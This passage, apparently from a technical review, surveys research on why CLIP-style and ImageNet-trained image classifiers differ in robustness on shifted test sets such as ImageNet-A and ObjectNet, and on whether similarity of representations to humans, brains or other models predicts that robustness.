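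To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed pictures that had both a caption and a class label. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced its training pictures back to the site and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. This text included the name of the class for 94% of the pictures. They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on these pictures, one with the captions, using CLIP's method, and the other with the class labels.

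The caption-trained network had a standard accuracy of 31.5%, compared with 48.7% for the label-trained one, probably because much of a Flickr caption has nothing to do with the object in the picture. But both kinds of network followed roughly the same line on the shifted test sets, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy without raising effective robustness.

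In a further experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP-style training produces robust models. They started with a vision transformer that had learned from the pictures without seeing the captions. They then labeled 1.7 million of the pictures by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network further on those labels. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust for their accuracy.

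This experiment still took its labels from captions, so it did not remove language entirely. Fang and colleagues accept that language has an indirect role, because captions let researchers train on varied pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

The other possible causes had little effect. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, including random words around the class name, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell. Mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Several networks trained on ImageNet with training objectives similar to CLIP's, but without text, had little or no effective robustness.

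Fang and colleagues conclude that the training pictures explain almost all of CLIP's robustness, but *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls it an open question which of CLIP's differences is responsible. The caption experiment is good evidence for Fang and colleagues' conclusion because the two networks saw exactly the same pictures. However, because of the baseline problem that Shi and colleagues later identified, part of the robustness that Fang and colleagues attribute to better training data may instead result from how they measured it.

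### Mixing data sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) compared sources of training pictures. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six collections of 5 to 15 million captioned pictures each. The pictures came from Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and two crawls of the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions.

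No training source was best on every test set. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on sketches, while those trained on Reddit pictures had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. The Reddit pictures come from 350 forums chosen because people mostly post photographs there, and perhaps pictures of belongings at home resemble ObjectNet's images more than stock photographs do.

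Combining two sources of training pictures did not combine their strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million pictures from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between the lines for each source alone. Using all 30 million pictures gave almost the same line. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions within a fixed total of 15 million, the line moved smoothly from one source's to the other's.

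Their explanation uses a Gaussian model like that of Miller and colleagues, in which each dataset has a direction that separates its two classes. Let θ be this direction for the training data, θ₁ for the standard test set and θ₂ for the shifted one, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is in each test set compared with the noise. After the probit transform, shifted accuracy is proportional to standard accuracy, with slope

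cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁).

The slope does not depend on the amount of training data. More data raises both accuracies, which moves a model along the line, as in Taori and colleagues' experiments. The slope changes only if the direction of the training data changes.

Suppose the two test sets are equally noisy. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the standard test set and 0.4 with the shifted one, so its slope is 0.5. Source B has a cosine of 0.6 with both, so its slope is 1. If the sources have equally strong signals, an equal mixture points halfway between them and has a slope of (0.4 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6), or 0.71. At 90% standard accuracy, the shifted accuracy is 74% for A, 90% for B and 82% for the mixture. Adding A to B therefore makes the model less robust at a given standard accuracy, even though its training pictures are more varied.

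An engineer can estimate the line for a mixture of data sources without training a model on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the class scores of two models, each trained on a different source, and the combined predictions fell on the line of a model trained on both.

Variety can still help when the sources differ in style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on chosen mixtures of photographs and images in other styles, then tested them on a style that was missing from the training data or included for only some classes. Models trained on a wide range of styles did better than those trained almost entirely on natural photographs. This result is more relevant to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch than to ImageNet-A, whose images are photographs.

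### Whether web-trained models have seen the test images

CLIP may do well because the hundreds of millions of web pictures it was trained on included the test images or very similar ones. Researchers outside OpenAI can't examine this data, but they can search LAION-400M, a public collection of similar size.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP model to turn every image into a vector. They counted a test image as having a near-duplicate if some training image had almost the same vector.

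| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |

Near-duplicate images can't explain the scores on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Only five ImageNet-A images, less than 0.1%, have near-duplicates, and ObjectNet has none. About 3% of the sketches are duplicated. The standard validation images overlap most with ImageNet's training set, which gives ImageNet-trained models a small advantage on the ordinary test.

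Training pictures can also help when they resemble a test image without being copies of it. On ImageNet-Sketch, a CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of sketches with no similar training picture and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. This correlation may not be causal, because unusual sketches may be harder for any model. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar pictures from the training data and retrained.

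They removed redundant images from LAION, leaving 200 million, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining data was therefore no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training set is. They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each reduced set.

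| Test set | Pictures removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

Accuracy hardly changed on the two sets of hard photographs. On sketches, the retrained model scored about 30 points above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same standard accuracy.

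However, the experiment removed only the closest pictures. After the deletions for ImageNet-A, LAION still had about 1.1 million pictures just outside the limit, eight times as many as ImageNet has at that distance. A model could still learn a good deal from these moderately similar pictures. Another result from the same study suggests that they matter, because the least similar half of the data contributed almost nothing on these tests. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues discarded the 100 million pictures least like any of the six test sets, a model trained on the rest scored 21.6% on ImageNet-A, the same as with all 200 million.

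The choice of web pictures for training can affect accuracy on ImageNet-A more than on other tests. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and one trained on LAION-400M learned from about the same number of pictures. Their standard accuracies (63.4% and 62.9%) and ObjectNet accuracies (44.1% and 43.9%) are close, but on ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model scores 31.4% and the LAION-400M model 21.6%. The most likely cause is a difference in the training pictures. OpenAI has not published its pictures, so nobody outside the company can check whether they include more from ImageNet-A's sources, such as Flickr and iNaturalist.

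### Fine-tuning can undo robustness

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data for a particular task, is the usual way to raise CLIP's standard accuracy. It is also the clearest example of standard accuracy rising while accuracy on hard images falls. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14, with 336 by 336 pixel input) on ImageNet.

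| Version of the model | Standard accuracy | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, before fine-tuning | 76.6 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 |
| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 76.1 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 |
| Average of the first and third rows' weights | 86.8 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 64.7 |

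Fine-tuning every layer raised standard accuracy by 9.6 points but lowered ImageNet-A accuracy by 12.3 points. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and fell on the other four shifted sets. Fine-tuning only the last layer reduced accuracy much less, so most of the loss on ImageNet-A came from changes to the representation.

Standard accuracy is also a poor indicator of the damage. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, on a smaller CLIP model. Accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points under distribution shift. A developer who chose the learning rate by standard accuracy could easily end up with the less robust model.

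The last row of the table shows their remedy, *WiSE-FT*. If θ₀ is the list of the model's weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ the list afterwards, the new model uses

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁,

where α is between 0 and 1. The table uses α = 0.5, which is a plain average. It needs no extra training, and the result runs as fast as a single model. The averaged model beat both of its parents on all six tests.

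If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the class scores. Suppose a photograph shows a lynx on a bridge. The zero-shot model gives "lynx" a score of 5 and "park bench" a score of 1, while the fine-tuned model gives them 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the combined model correctly labels the photograph "lynx". Wortsman and colleagues found that the two models often make different mistakes, and that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images while the fine-tuned one is more confident on ordinary images. The averaged scores therefore tend to favor the prediction of whichever model is better suited to the image.

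This reasoning doesn't apply to fine-tuning all layers, because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging seems to work here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot model and keeps the weights close to that model's, but Wortsman and colleagues don't give a full explanation.

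*TRACER* (2026) still describes this trade-off as a central challenge and lists several successors to WiSE-FT, including one that chooses α for each image based on the models' uncertainty. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) combines weight averaging with a penalty during fine-tuning that limits how far the model's behaviour changes, and reports gains in both kinds of accuracy across many CLIP designs. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions and tests it on two small CLIP models, using test sets that include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

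### Small models and single runs

In matched training, the experimenter varies the factor being tested and holds the rest fixed, so other differences between the models can't explain the result. This allowed Fang and colleagues to separate the effect of captions from the effect of images, which they couldn't have done by ranking already trained image-text models.

Two training runs with the same data and settings do not give identical networks, so chance can still produce a difference in accuracy. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures closest to ImageNetV2, only 0.14% of the training data, accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.3 points. Those pictures had hardly hurt accuracy, so most of the rise is probably luck. By this standard, the 0.3-point loss on ImageNet-A after pruning and the 0.13-point gain from style transfer, which amounts to about ten photographs, are both indistinguishable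 from zero. Repeated runs would show whether such small differences are real, and the 2026 study of simplicity penalties does average its results over three runs.

Repeating these experiments takes a lot of computing. Each of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models took several days on eight processors, and a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), needed about 28 models of the same small design. Nguyen and colleagues mostly used 15 million pictures or fewer because of the computing required for larger sets, citing 18 days on 592 processors for one CLIP model trained on 400 million. They argue that small models are still informative because CLIP models trained on 15 million pictures or fewer fall on the same lines as OpenAI's.

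The evidence that training pictures matter more than captions is weakest for ImageNet-A, where the results do not follow a single line and small models score close to zero. The networks that Fang and colleagues trained on recovered Flickr captions got only 2% to 3% of its images right, which is too low to show a difference, and Nguyen and colleagues did not use the set. The evidence therefore comes mainly from ObjectNet, ImageNetV2, renditions and sketches.

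## Surveys relating similarity of representations to robustness

When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, changes to its representation caused most of its drop in accuracy on ImageNet-A. A network's representation may therefore help predict its accuracy on hard images better than standard accuracy does alone. Several surveys have tested this by measuring how closely the representations of many trained networks resemble those of people, brains or other networks.

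### Measuring similarity

Two representations are hard to compare number by number. ResNet-50 describes an image with 2,048 numbers, another network may use 768, and a person can't report their representation as a list of numbers. Researchers therefore measure how similar pairs of images are in each representation and compare those similarities. The table gives invented similarities, from 0 to 10, for photographs of an alligator, a lizard, a floating log and a canoe. The person's similarities are ratings, and the network's are calculated from the distances between its vectors.

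| Pair | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Alligator and lizard | 9 | 6 |
| Alligator and log | 3 | 8 |
| Alligator and canoe | 2 | 5 |
| Lizard and log | 4 | 3 |
| Lizard and canoe | 1 | 1 |
| Log and canoe | 5 | 7 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns, which uses the sizes of the numbers, is 0.43. The Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, is 0.49.

*Triplet agreement* breaks the comparison into questions such as "is i closer to j than to k?" There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these for n images, or 12 for four images. The person and the network agree on nine of the 12, or 75%, where guessing would give 50%. All three disagreements involve the alligator and the log. For example, the person judges the alligator closer to the lizard than to the log, while the network's representation of the alligator is closer to that of the log.

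*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a common measure for comparing two networks, subtracts the average vector from each network's representations. It then computes the similarity between every pair of inputs in each network and scores how well the two sets of similarities match, from 0 to 1.

The same arithmetic can measure a network's similarity to people, to a brain or to another model. For people, the first column holds human judgements. For a brain, it holds the similarity between the patterns of activity that two images evoke in some brain area, and for another model, it holds similarities computed from that model's vectors. These three similarities are separate properties of a network. For instance, similarity to ResNet-50 tends to lower a network's score on ImageNet-A, because ResNet-50 was used to filter the images in that dataset.

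### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Many studies first fit each network's representation to the human or brain data by reweighting and mixing its features. This usually improves the match but can hide which network was most similar before the fitting. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this happens.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to about 4.5 million human answers to an odd-one-out task, in which participants saw three photographs and picked the one that didn't belong. In the invented example, a person would pick the log, because the alligator and the lizard are the most similar pair, whereas the network would pick the lizard. For a representation of 2,048 numbers, a full fit has about four million adjustable weights.

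They then used one fitted network in place of the human participants. They had it generate answers with as much random variation as real people's, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. The network that generated the answers should have predicted them best, but it did so in less than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of answers. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the procedure works to some degree, but the errors consistently favoured certain networks, and more data did not remove them. A survey that relies on fitted similarity may therefore rank the wrong network first.

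Measures that involve no fitting can also give conflicting results. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared pairs of ImageNet networks separately on images that the two classified alike and images that they classified differently. The representations were more similar on the second group according to CKA and other measures that use all the images at once, although one would expect the reverse. Only a measure based on each image's ten nearest neighbours gave the expected order, and the difference was slight.

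### Why resembling people might help

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) give a theoretical reason to expect that a model's performance is related to how similar its representations are to people's. Their main argument is about *few-shot learning*, which means learning a new class from a handful of examples.

Suppose a teacher can see a new object that a student can't. The student has to work out where it belongs among n objects they both know, using only the teacher's answers to triplet questions. If the teacher's and student's representations match perfectly, the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions in which the objects vary.

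Now suppose that the two disagree on a share ε of all triplets. An answer that is true in the teacher's representation is then false in the student's with probability ε, as if it had travelled down a noisy line that sometimes flips a yes to a no. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, the useful information that each answer carries:

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

The student needs 1/C times as many answers as before. With 10% disagreement, C is 0.53 and the student needs 1.9 times as many. With 30%, it needs 8.4 times as many. With 50%, no number of answers is enough, because each is as likely to be false as true. But with 90% disagreement, it again needs only 1.9 times as many, since it can reverse every answer and be right nine times in ten. Learning performance should therefore form a U-shape when plotted against similarity, with the worst results in the middle.

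The left side of the U-shaped curve requires an unusual student that reverses most human similarity judgements, for example by rating an alligator as more like a canoe than a lizard. The argument also treats disagreements as random, but a real network's disagreements follow a pattern, as with the alligator and the log, so collecting more answers about the same pair of objects won't correct them.

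Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect robustness to changes of style, such as sketches, to follow a U-shape as similarity increases. But for adversarial examples, which they define as the objects on which teacher and student disagree most, they prove that robustness should on average rise steadily with similarity. ImageNet-A fits this definition poorly, because its builders chose images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and those need not be the images on which another network disagrees most with people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also note that classification accuracy is only a rough proxy for disagreement between representations, and that using accuracy may bring back part of the U-shape.

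### The survey of 491 models

To test the theory, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 networks from a public library with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The judgements covered six sets of images, and each network's similarity score is its average over the six. Sucholutsky and Griffiths computed the score in three ways (Pearson, Spearman and triplet agreement). They did not fit the representations to the human data, so the problem that Avitan and Golan found doesn't arise.

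They then compared the five networks most similar to people, the five closest to the average and the five least similar. The table gives each group's mean top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Test set and measure of similarity | Five most similar | Five nearest the average | Five least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, Pearson | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-A, Spearman | 46.8 | 12.3 | 21.8 |
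| ImageNet-A, triplets | 44.6 | 18.4 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet-R, Pearson | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, Pearson | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The most similar networks did best in every row, and the least similar ones beat the average ones. On ImageNet-A, the most similar networks led the average ones by 50 points using the Pearson measure and 26 using triplets, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the similarity measure.

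Each row describes only 15 of the 491 networks, and the averages don't account for standard accuracy. The groups may also reflect particular model families. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that every BEiT network, a type of vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden patches, had very low similarity to people. Their list has four BEiT networks, enough to make up most of a group of five. The 30.9% may therefore reflect how well BEiT does on ImageNet-A more than any general effect of low similarity.

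The correlations across all 491 networks are better evidence, and they do take standard accuracy into account. Sucholutsky and Griffiths computed partial correlations: they subtracted from each quantity what a straight line predicts from standard accuracy, then correlated what was left. Because they expected a U-shape, they replaced each similarity score x with its squared distance from the average,

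z² = ((x − μ) / σ)²,

where μ is the mean over all the networks and σ the standard deviation. A network far above the average and one equally far below it get the same value. With ImageNet-A accuracy, the partial correlations were 0.24 for the Pearson measure, 0.15 for Spearman and 0.16 for triplets. All three are statistically significant. Squaring them gives the share of the remaining variation that similarity accounts for, which is about 2% to 6%.

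These figures probably understate the link, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that squaring weakened the correlations with ImageNet-A, though it slightly strengthened those with renditions and sketches. The weakening agrees with their theory, which predicts a steady rise for adversarial examples. Squaring also places the bottom of the U at the average network, whereas the theory places it at 50% agreement with people, which the average network may not have.

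### Whether similarity predicts better than standard accuracy

A partial correlation above zero shows that similarity adds some information to standard accuracy, but not that it is the better predictor. Other figures in the same paper suggest that the squared similarity score is a much weaker predictor than standard accuracy. Across these networks, standard accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 with ImageNet-A accuracy, which accounts for about 66% of the variation. The squared similarity scores account for 2% to 6% of the remaining 34%, or one to two percentage points of the total.

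An invented case shows how a poor predictor can still have a respectable partial correlation. Suppose similarity has a correlation of 0.4 with ImageNet-A accuracy and 0.3 with standard accuracy. Its partial correlation with ImageNet-A accuracy is then

(0.4 − 0.81 × 0.3) / √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.3²)) = 0.28,

which is higher than any of the three that Sucholutsky and Griffiths report. Yet on its own, similarity would account for only 16% of the variation.

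Even the small addition is uncertain, for a reason the paper doesn't discuss. ImageNet-A accuracy bends at ResNet-50's standard accuracy, and subtracting a straight line can't remove that bend. The five invented networks below follow the bend exactly, so standard accuracy alone determines their ImageNet-A accuracy.

| Standard accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Straight-line prediction | Left over | Similarity, in standard deviations from the mean | z² |
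|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 2 | −6 | +8 | −1.41 | 2 |
| 72 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −0.71 | 0.5 |
| 76 | 2 | 14 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 22 | 24 | −2 | +0.71 | 0.5 |
| 84 | 42 | 34 | +8 | +1.41 | 2 |

In this example, similarity to people is just standard accuracy on another scale. But z² is high for the same networks that the straight line underestimates, and its partial correlation with ImageNet-A accuracy is 0.96. Real networks are much less regular, so the bend may explain only part of the correlations of 0.15 to 0.24, though with values this small it could be a large part. Fitting separate lines on either side of the bend, as Taori and colleagues did, would reduce the problem.

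The bend can't explain the results on renditions and sketches, which weren't filtered using a model. The partial correlations with z² on those images were between 0.16 and 0.19, about as large as on ImageNet-A. This is some evidence that similarity provides information of its own.

That information may still come from the training data. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that networks trained first on the larger ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, were more similar to people than networks trained only on the usual 1,000 classes. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of pre-training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2% to 11%. If more data raises both similarity and accuracy on hard images, the two will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Similarity could still help someone choose among networks whose training data is secret, but making a network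 more similar to people by some other means might not make it more robust. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report the effect of the data but don't consider it when interpreting their robustness results. They say these results show that similarity to people is often sufficient for robustness, which a survey of already trained models can't establish.

Many of the networks are closely related, as in Taori and colleagues' survey, so the reported p-values understate the uncertainty. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that networks in the same family tend to cluster. Almost all the MobileNets, which are small networks for phones, have low to medium similarity, and almost all the networks in the NFNet family have high similarity.

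Similarity was most informative when researchers measured it on images like those in the test. In the few-shot experiments, it accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned everyday objects from one example each, less for pictures of clothing, and even less for handwritten digits. ImageNet-A's oddly framed animals and cluttered scenes may also differ from the images that people judged.

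### Similarity to brains

Brain recordings provide a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale. *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* (Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 ImageNet-trained networks with human brain activity recorded by functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. The comparison covered four areas of the visual system. The early areas, V1 and V2, respond mainly to edges and simple patterns, and the later areas, V4 and IT, respond to more complex shapes and whole objects.

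The study measured effective robustness, so standard accuracy can't explain the results directly. Networks that were more robust to changes of texture were consistently more similar to V1 and V2. For V4 and IT, similarity correlated with robustness only when the volunteers viewed synthetic images in the scanner, not natural ones.

These results are almost the reverse of what one might hope for in a predictor of accuracy on hard photographs, since IT is the area most closely tied to recognising objects and natural images are the closest match to ImageNet-A. The most consistent result came from the early areas and concerned changes of texture, which are a small part of what makes natural photographs hard. With four areas and two kinds of image for every robustness test, some isolated correlations would turn up by chance. The agreement between V1 and V2 across both kinds of image is harder to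 attribute to chance.

In a larger survey, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested 118 networks on perturbed images, and the version published in January 2026 has 144. They took each network's scores on 105 tests from Brain-Score, a public library that compares networks with brain recordings and human behaviour, and measured the network's accuracy on images that a strong automated attack had slightly altered. For each group of tests, the table gives the share of the variation in this accuracy that the group's average score explains.

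| Average score | Weakest attack (%) | Middle (%) | Strongest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to brain recordings | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Similarity to human behaviour | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on image tests | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

The last row combines ordinary accuracy scores, including those on ImageNet, ObjectNet and corrupted images. This combination predicted robustness to the two weaker attacks better than either kind of similarity did, but none of the measures predicted robustness to the strongest attack well. The survey didn't correct the similarity scores for standard accuracy, so it can't show whether they improve the prediction beyond what accuracy alone gives.

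Some individual tests predicted robustness better than the averages did. Among the brain tests, similarity to V2's responses to natural textures best predicted robustness under the strongest attack, while tests based on functional MRI tended to have the most negative correlations. Hoak and colleagues suggest that developers could train networks to do well on the most predictive tests. But 105 tests at three strengths of attack give 315 correlations, and about 16 would pass the usual threshold for significance even if no test were related to robustness.

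The pattern also changed between versions of the study. In the first version, which used 118 networks, the brain tests had steadier and more positive correlations as the attack grew stronger, while results for the image tests varied widely from one test to another. A year later, the second version used 144 networks and a different correlation coefficient, and the results for the two groups were reversed.

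The robust networks also formed a tight cluster when Hoak and colleagues plotted all the networks by their similarity scores. They take this as evidence that a particular kind of similarity leads to robustness. A simpler explanation is that most of the robust networks had undergone adversarial training, which would give them similar scores on many tests.

Robustness to perturbations doesn't guarantee human-like classification either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tested 17 robust networks on images that were made without using those networks. The networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks had learned some of what people see in these images. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images came from a search for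 disagreements.

### Shape, texture and other human-like habits

A narrower kind of similarity is whether a network relies on the same features as people. People recognise objects mostly by shape, while many networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. *Shape bias* is the share of answers that name the shape, out of those that name either the shape or the texture. People average 0.96, and a standard ResNet-50 scores 0.21.

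If texture misleads networks on hard photographs, networks with more shape bias should do better on ImageNet-A. Gavrikov and Keuper tested this in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* with 48 ResNet-50 networks trained only on ImageNet. The networks differed in training method, so differences in architecture or data source couldn't produce any correlation between shape bias and accuracy.

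The result was close to the opposite of the prediction. Networks with more shape bias had lower standard accuracy, with no clear exceptions, and the only networks that improved much on ImageNet-A were strongly biased towards texture. But texture bias alone wasn't enough. The network that relied on texture most, with a shape bias of 0.13, scored 10.4 points below the best network on ImageNet-A, whose shape bias was 0.17.

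Both of those networks used modern training recipes designed to raise standard accuracy. The recipes may have increased both ImageNet-A accuracy and reliance on texture, so the reliance on texture may not be what improved accuracy. The survey is still evidence against using shape bias as a predictor, because among these networks, those with more human-like scores were usually less accurate.

Hoak and colleagues, by contrast, found that shape bias was one of the best predictors of resistance to strong perturbations. Adversarial training probably explains much of the difference, because it tends to increase both shape bias and resistance to perturbations while lowering standard accuracy. When Gavrikov and Keuper left out the adversarially trained networks, shape bias correlated only moderately with accuracy on renditions, sketches and similar images, and not at all with accuracy on the other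 groups of tests. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy first rose with shape bias and then fell.

Gavrikov and Keuper also tested how networks use coarse and fine detail. People can easily recognise a blurred photograph, which keeps only the coarse detail, but not one that keeps only the finest detail and looks mostly like noise. Networks that could use some of this fine detail, and were less human-like in this respect, tended to be more accurate on ordinary, corrupted and stylised images. Even the best of them recognised only 9% of the fine-detail pictures on average.

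Evidence on a third habit, the range of detail used to recognise objects, suggests the opposite. People use a narrow range, neither very coarse nor very fine, and networks use a wider one. A narrower, more human-like range seemed to be necessary for good accuracy on everything except perturbed images, but many networks with a narrow range still did poorly. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that no single habit explains how well a network handles unfamiliar images.

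In the same survey, standard accuracy was a good predictor of a network's average score on the other tests, excluding perturbed images and one set of stylised images, with a correlation of 0.79. Accuracy on a newer set of artificially corrupted images had a slightly higher correlation, 0.83, but with 48 networks the difference could easily be chance.

### Similarity between models

Networks that classify ordinary images well tend to have similar representations. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) predicted each network's representation from that of the most accurate network in their collection. The better the prediction worked, the more accurate the network was on ImageNet and the better its representation predicted human brain activity.

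Yu, Ma and colleagues connect all three to a property called *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which an image's nearest neighbours spread out. If the neighbours lie along a line, doubling the distance from the image takes in about twice as many of them. On a flat sheet, it takes in about four times as many, and in m dimensions about 2^m times as many. This relationship let them estimate m from the distances to the nearest neighbours, mostly the nearest 100. Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate, more similar to the best network and more similar to the brain.

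Their measure of generalisation is accuracy on ImageNet itself, so these correlations give no direct evidence about hard images. But they show that similarity to the brain and similarity to the best network both rise with standard accuracy, so surveys of either kind need to correct for accuracy. The comparisons also rely on fitted predictions, and fitting could blur the differences between networks as it did in Avitan and Golan's simulations, although those used human choices and not brain recordings.

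An earlier study had proposed that adversarially trained networks all converge on much the same representation. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed that on ImageNet, networks trained against stronger perturbations had more similar representations by four measures, but the networks' predictions agreed less as their representations became more similar. On two smaller datasets, only the nearest-neighbour measure showed a significant trend in similarity.

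Klabunde and colleagues traced the networks' disagreement to the last layer. Retraining that layer made the networks' answers more alike. Comparisons of representations leave this layer out, so they can miss differences that directly affect accuracy.

### Direct comparisons with standard accuracy

Few studies compare standard accuracy with another predictor of performance on hard photographs. The closest is *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024), which measures how serious a network's mistakes are. Calling a cat a dog is a smaller mistake than calling it a car, because cats are closer to dogs than to cars in WordNet, the hierarchy of concepts from which ImageNet takes its classes.

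To measure this, they find the smallest category in the hierarchy that contains both the right class and the network's answer. If all classes count equally, the distance between the two is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes in that category. Confusing two dog breeds whose smallest shared category has eight classes gives a distance of 3. Confusing a dog with a car gives about 10 if the only category containing both is the full list of 1,000 classes. A network's score is the average distance over its mistakes on ordinary ImageNet images.

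Shi, Gare and colleagues tested 36 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and 39 image-text models on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and three other distribution-shifted test sets. Across the whole group, standard accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on these sets, because image-text models do much better on hard images than expected from their standard accuracy. The severity of a model's mistakes had a strong linear correlation with its accuracy on the shifted sets, and both kinds of model fell on the same line.

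They explain this by the features that networks learn. A network that recognises an ostrich by its long legs and neck will sometimes misclassify it as a crane or a flamingo, while one that relies on the grass behind it may misclassify it as a lion. The legs and neck are still useful in unfamiliar photographs, where the grass may be missing. In a simulation with two simple classifiers, the one that relied on features that persist across datasets made less severe mistakes and did better on shifted data, although it was less accurate on ordinary data.

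This is the best evidence that a measure can predict accuracy on hard images more reliably than standard accuracy does. However, it concerns models' answers, not their representations. WordNet is a human classification, so the score measures a kind of similarity to people, but a network could group images much as people do and still score badly because of its last layer. The score's advantage also depends on comparing image-text models together with networks trained only on ImageNet. Researchers had long assumed that ImageNet-only networks rank in the same order by seriousness of mistakes as by standard accuracy, so they largely stopped reporting seriousness. Part of the gain may therefore come from distinguishing image-text models from the rest, which a label for the type of training could also do.

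Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, did compare a property of representations with standard accuracy, though for a different task. They treat the vectors of all the images in a class as a cloud of points and measure the cloud's shape. Their theory links the shape to N, the number of random directions that a linear classifier needs in order to separate P such clouds:

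N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius, and Ψ, called utility, ranges from 0 to 1. All three give more weight to points that matter more for separating the classes. Halving D halves N, so clouds with a lower effective dimension make the familiar classes easier to tell apart.

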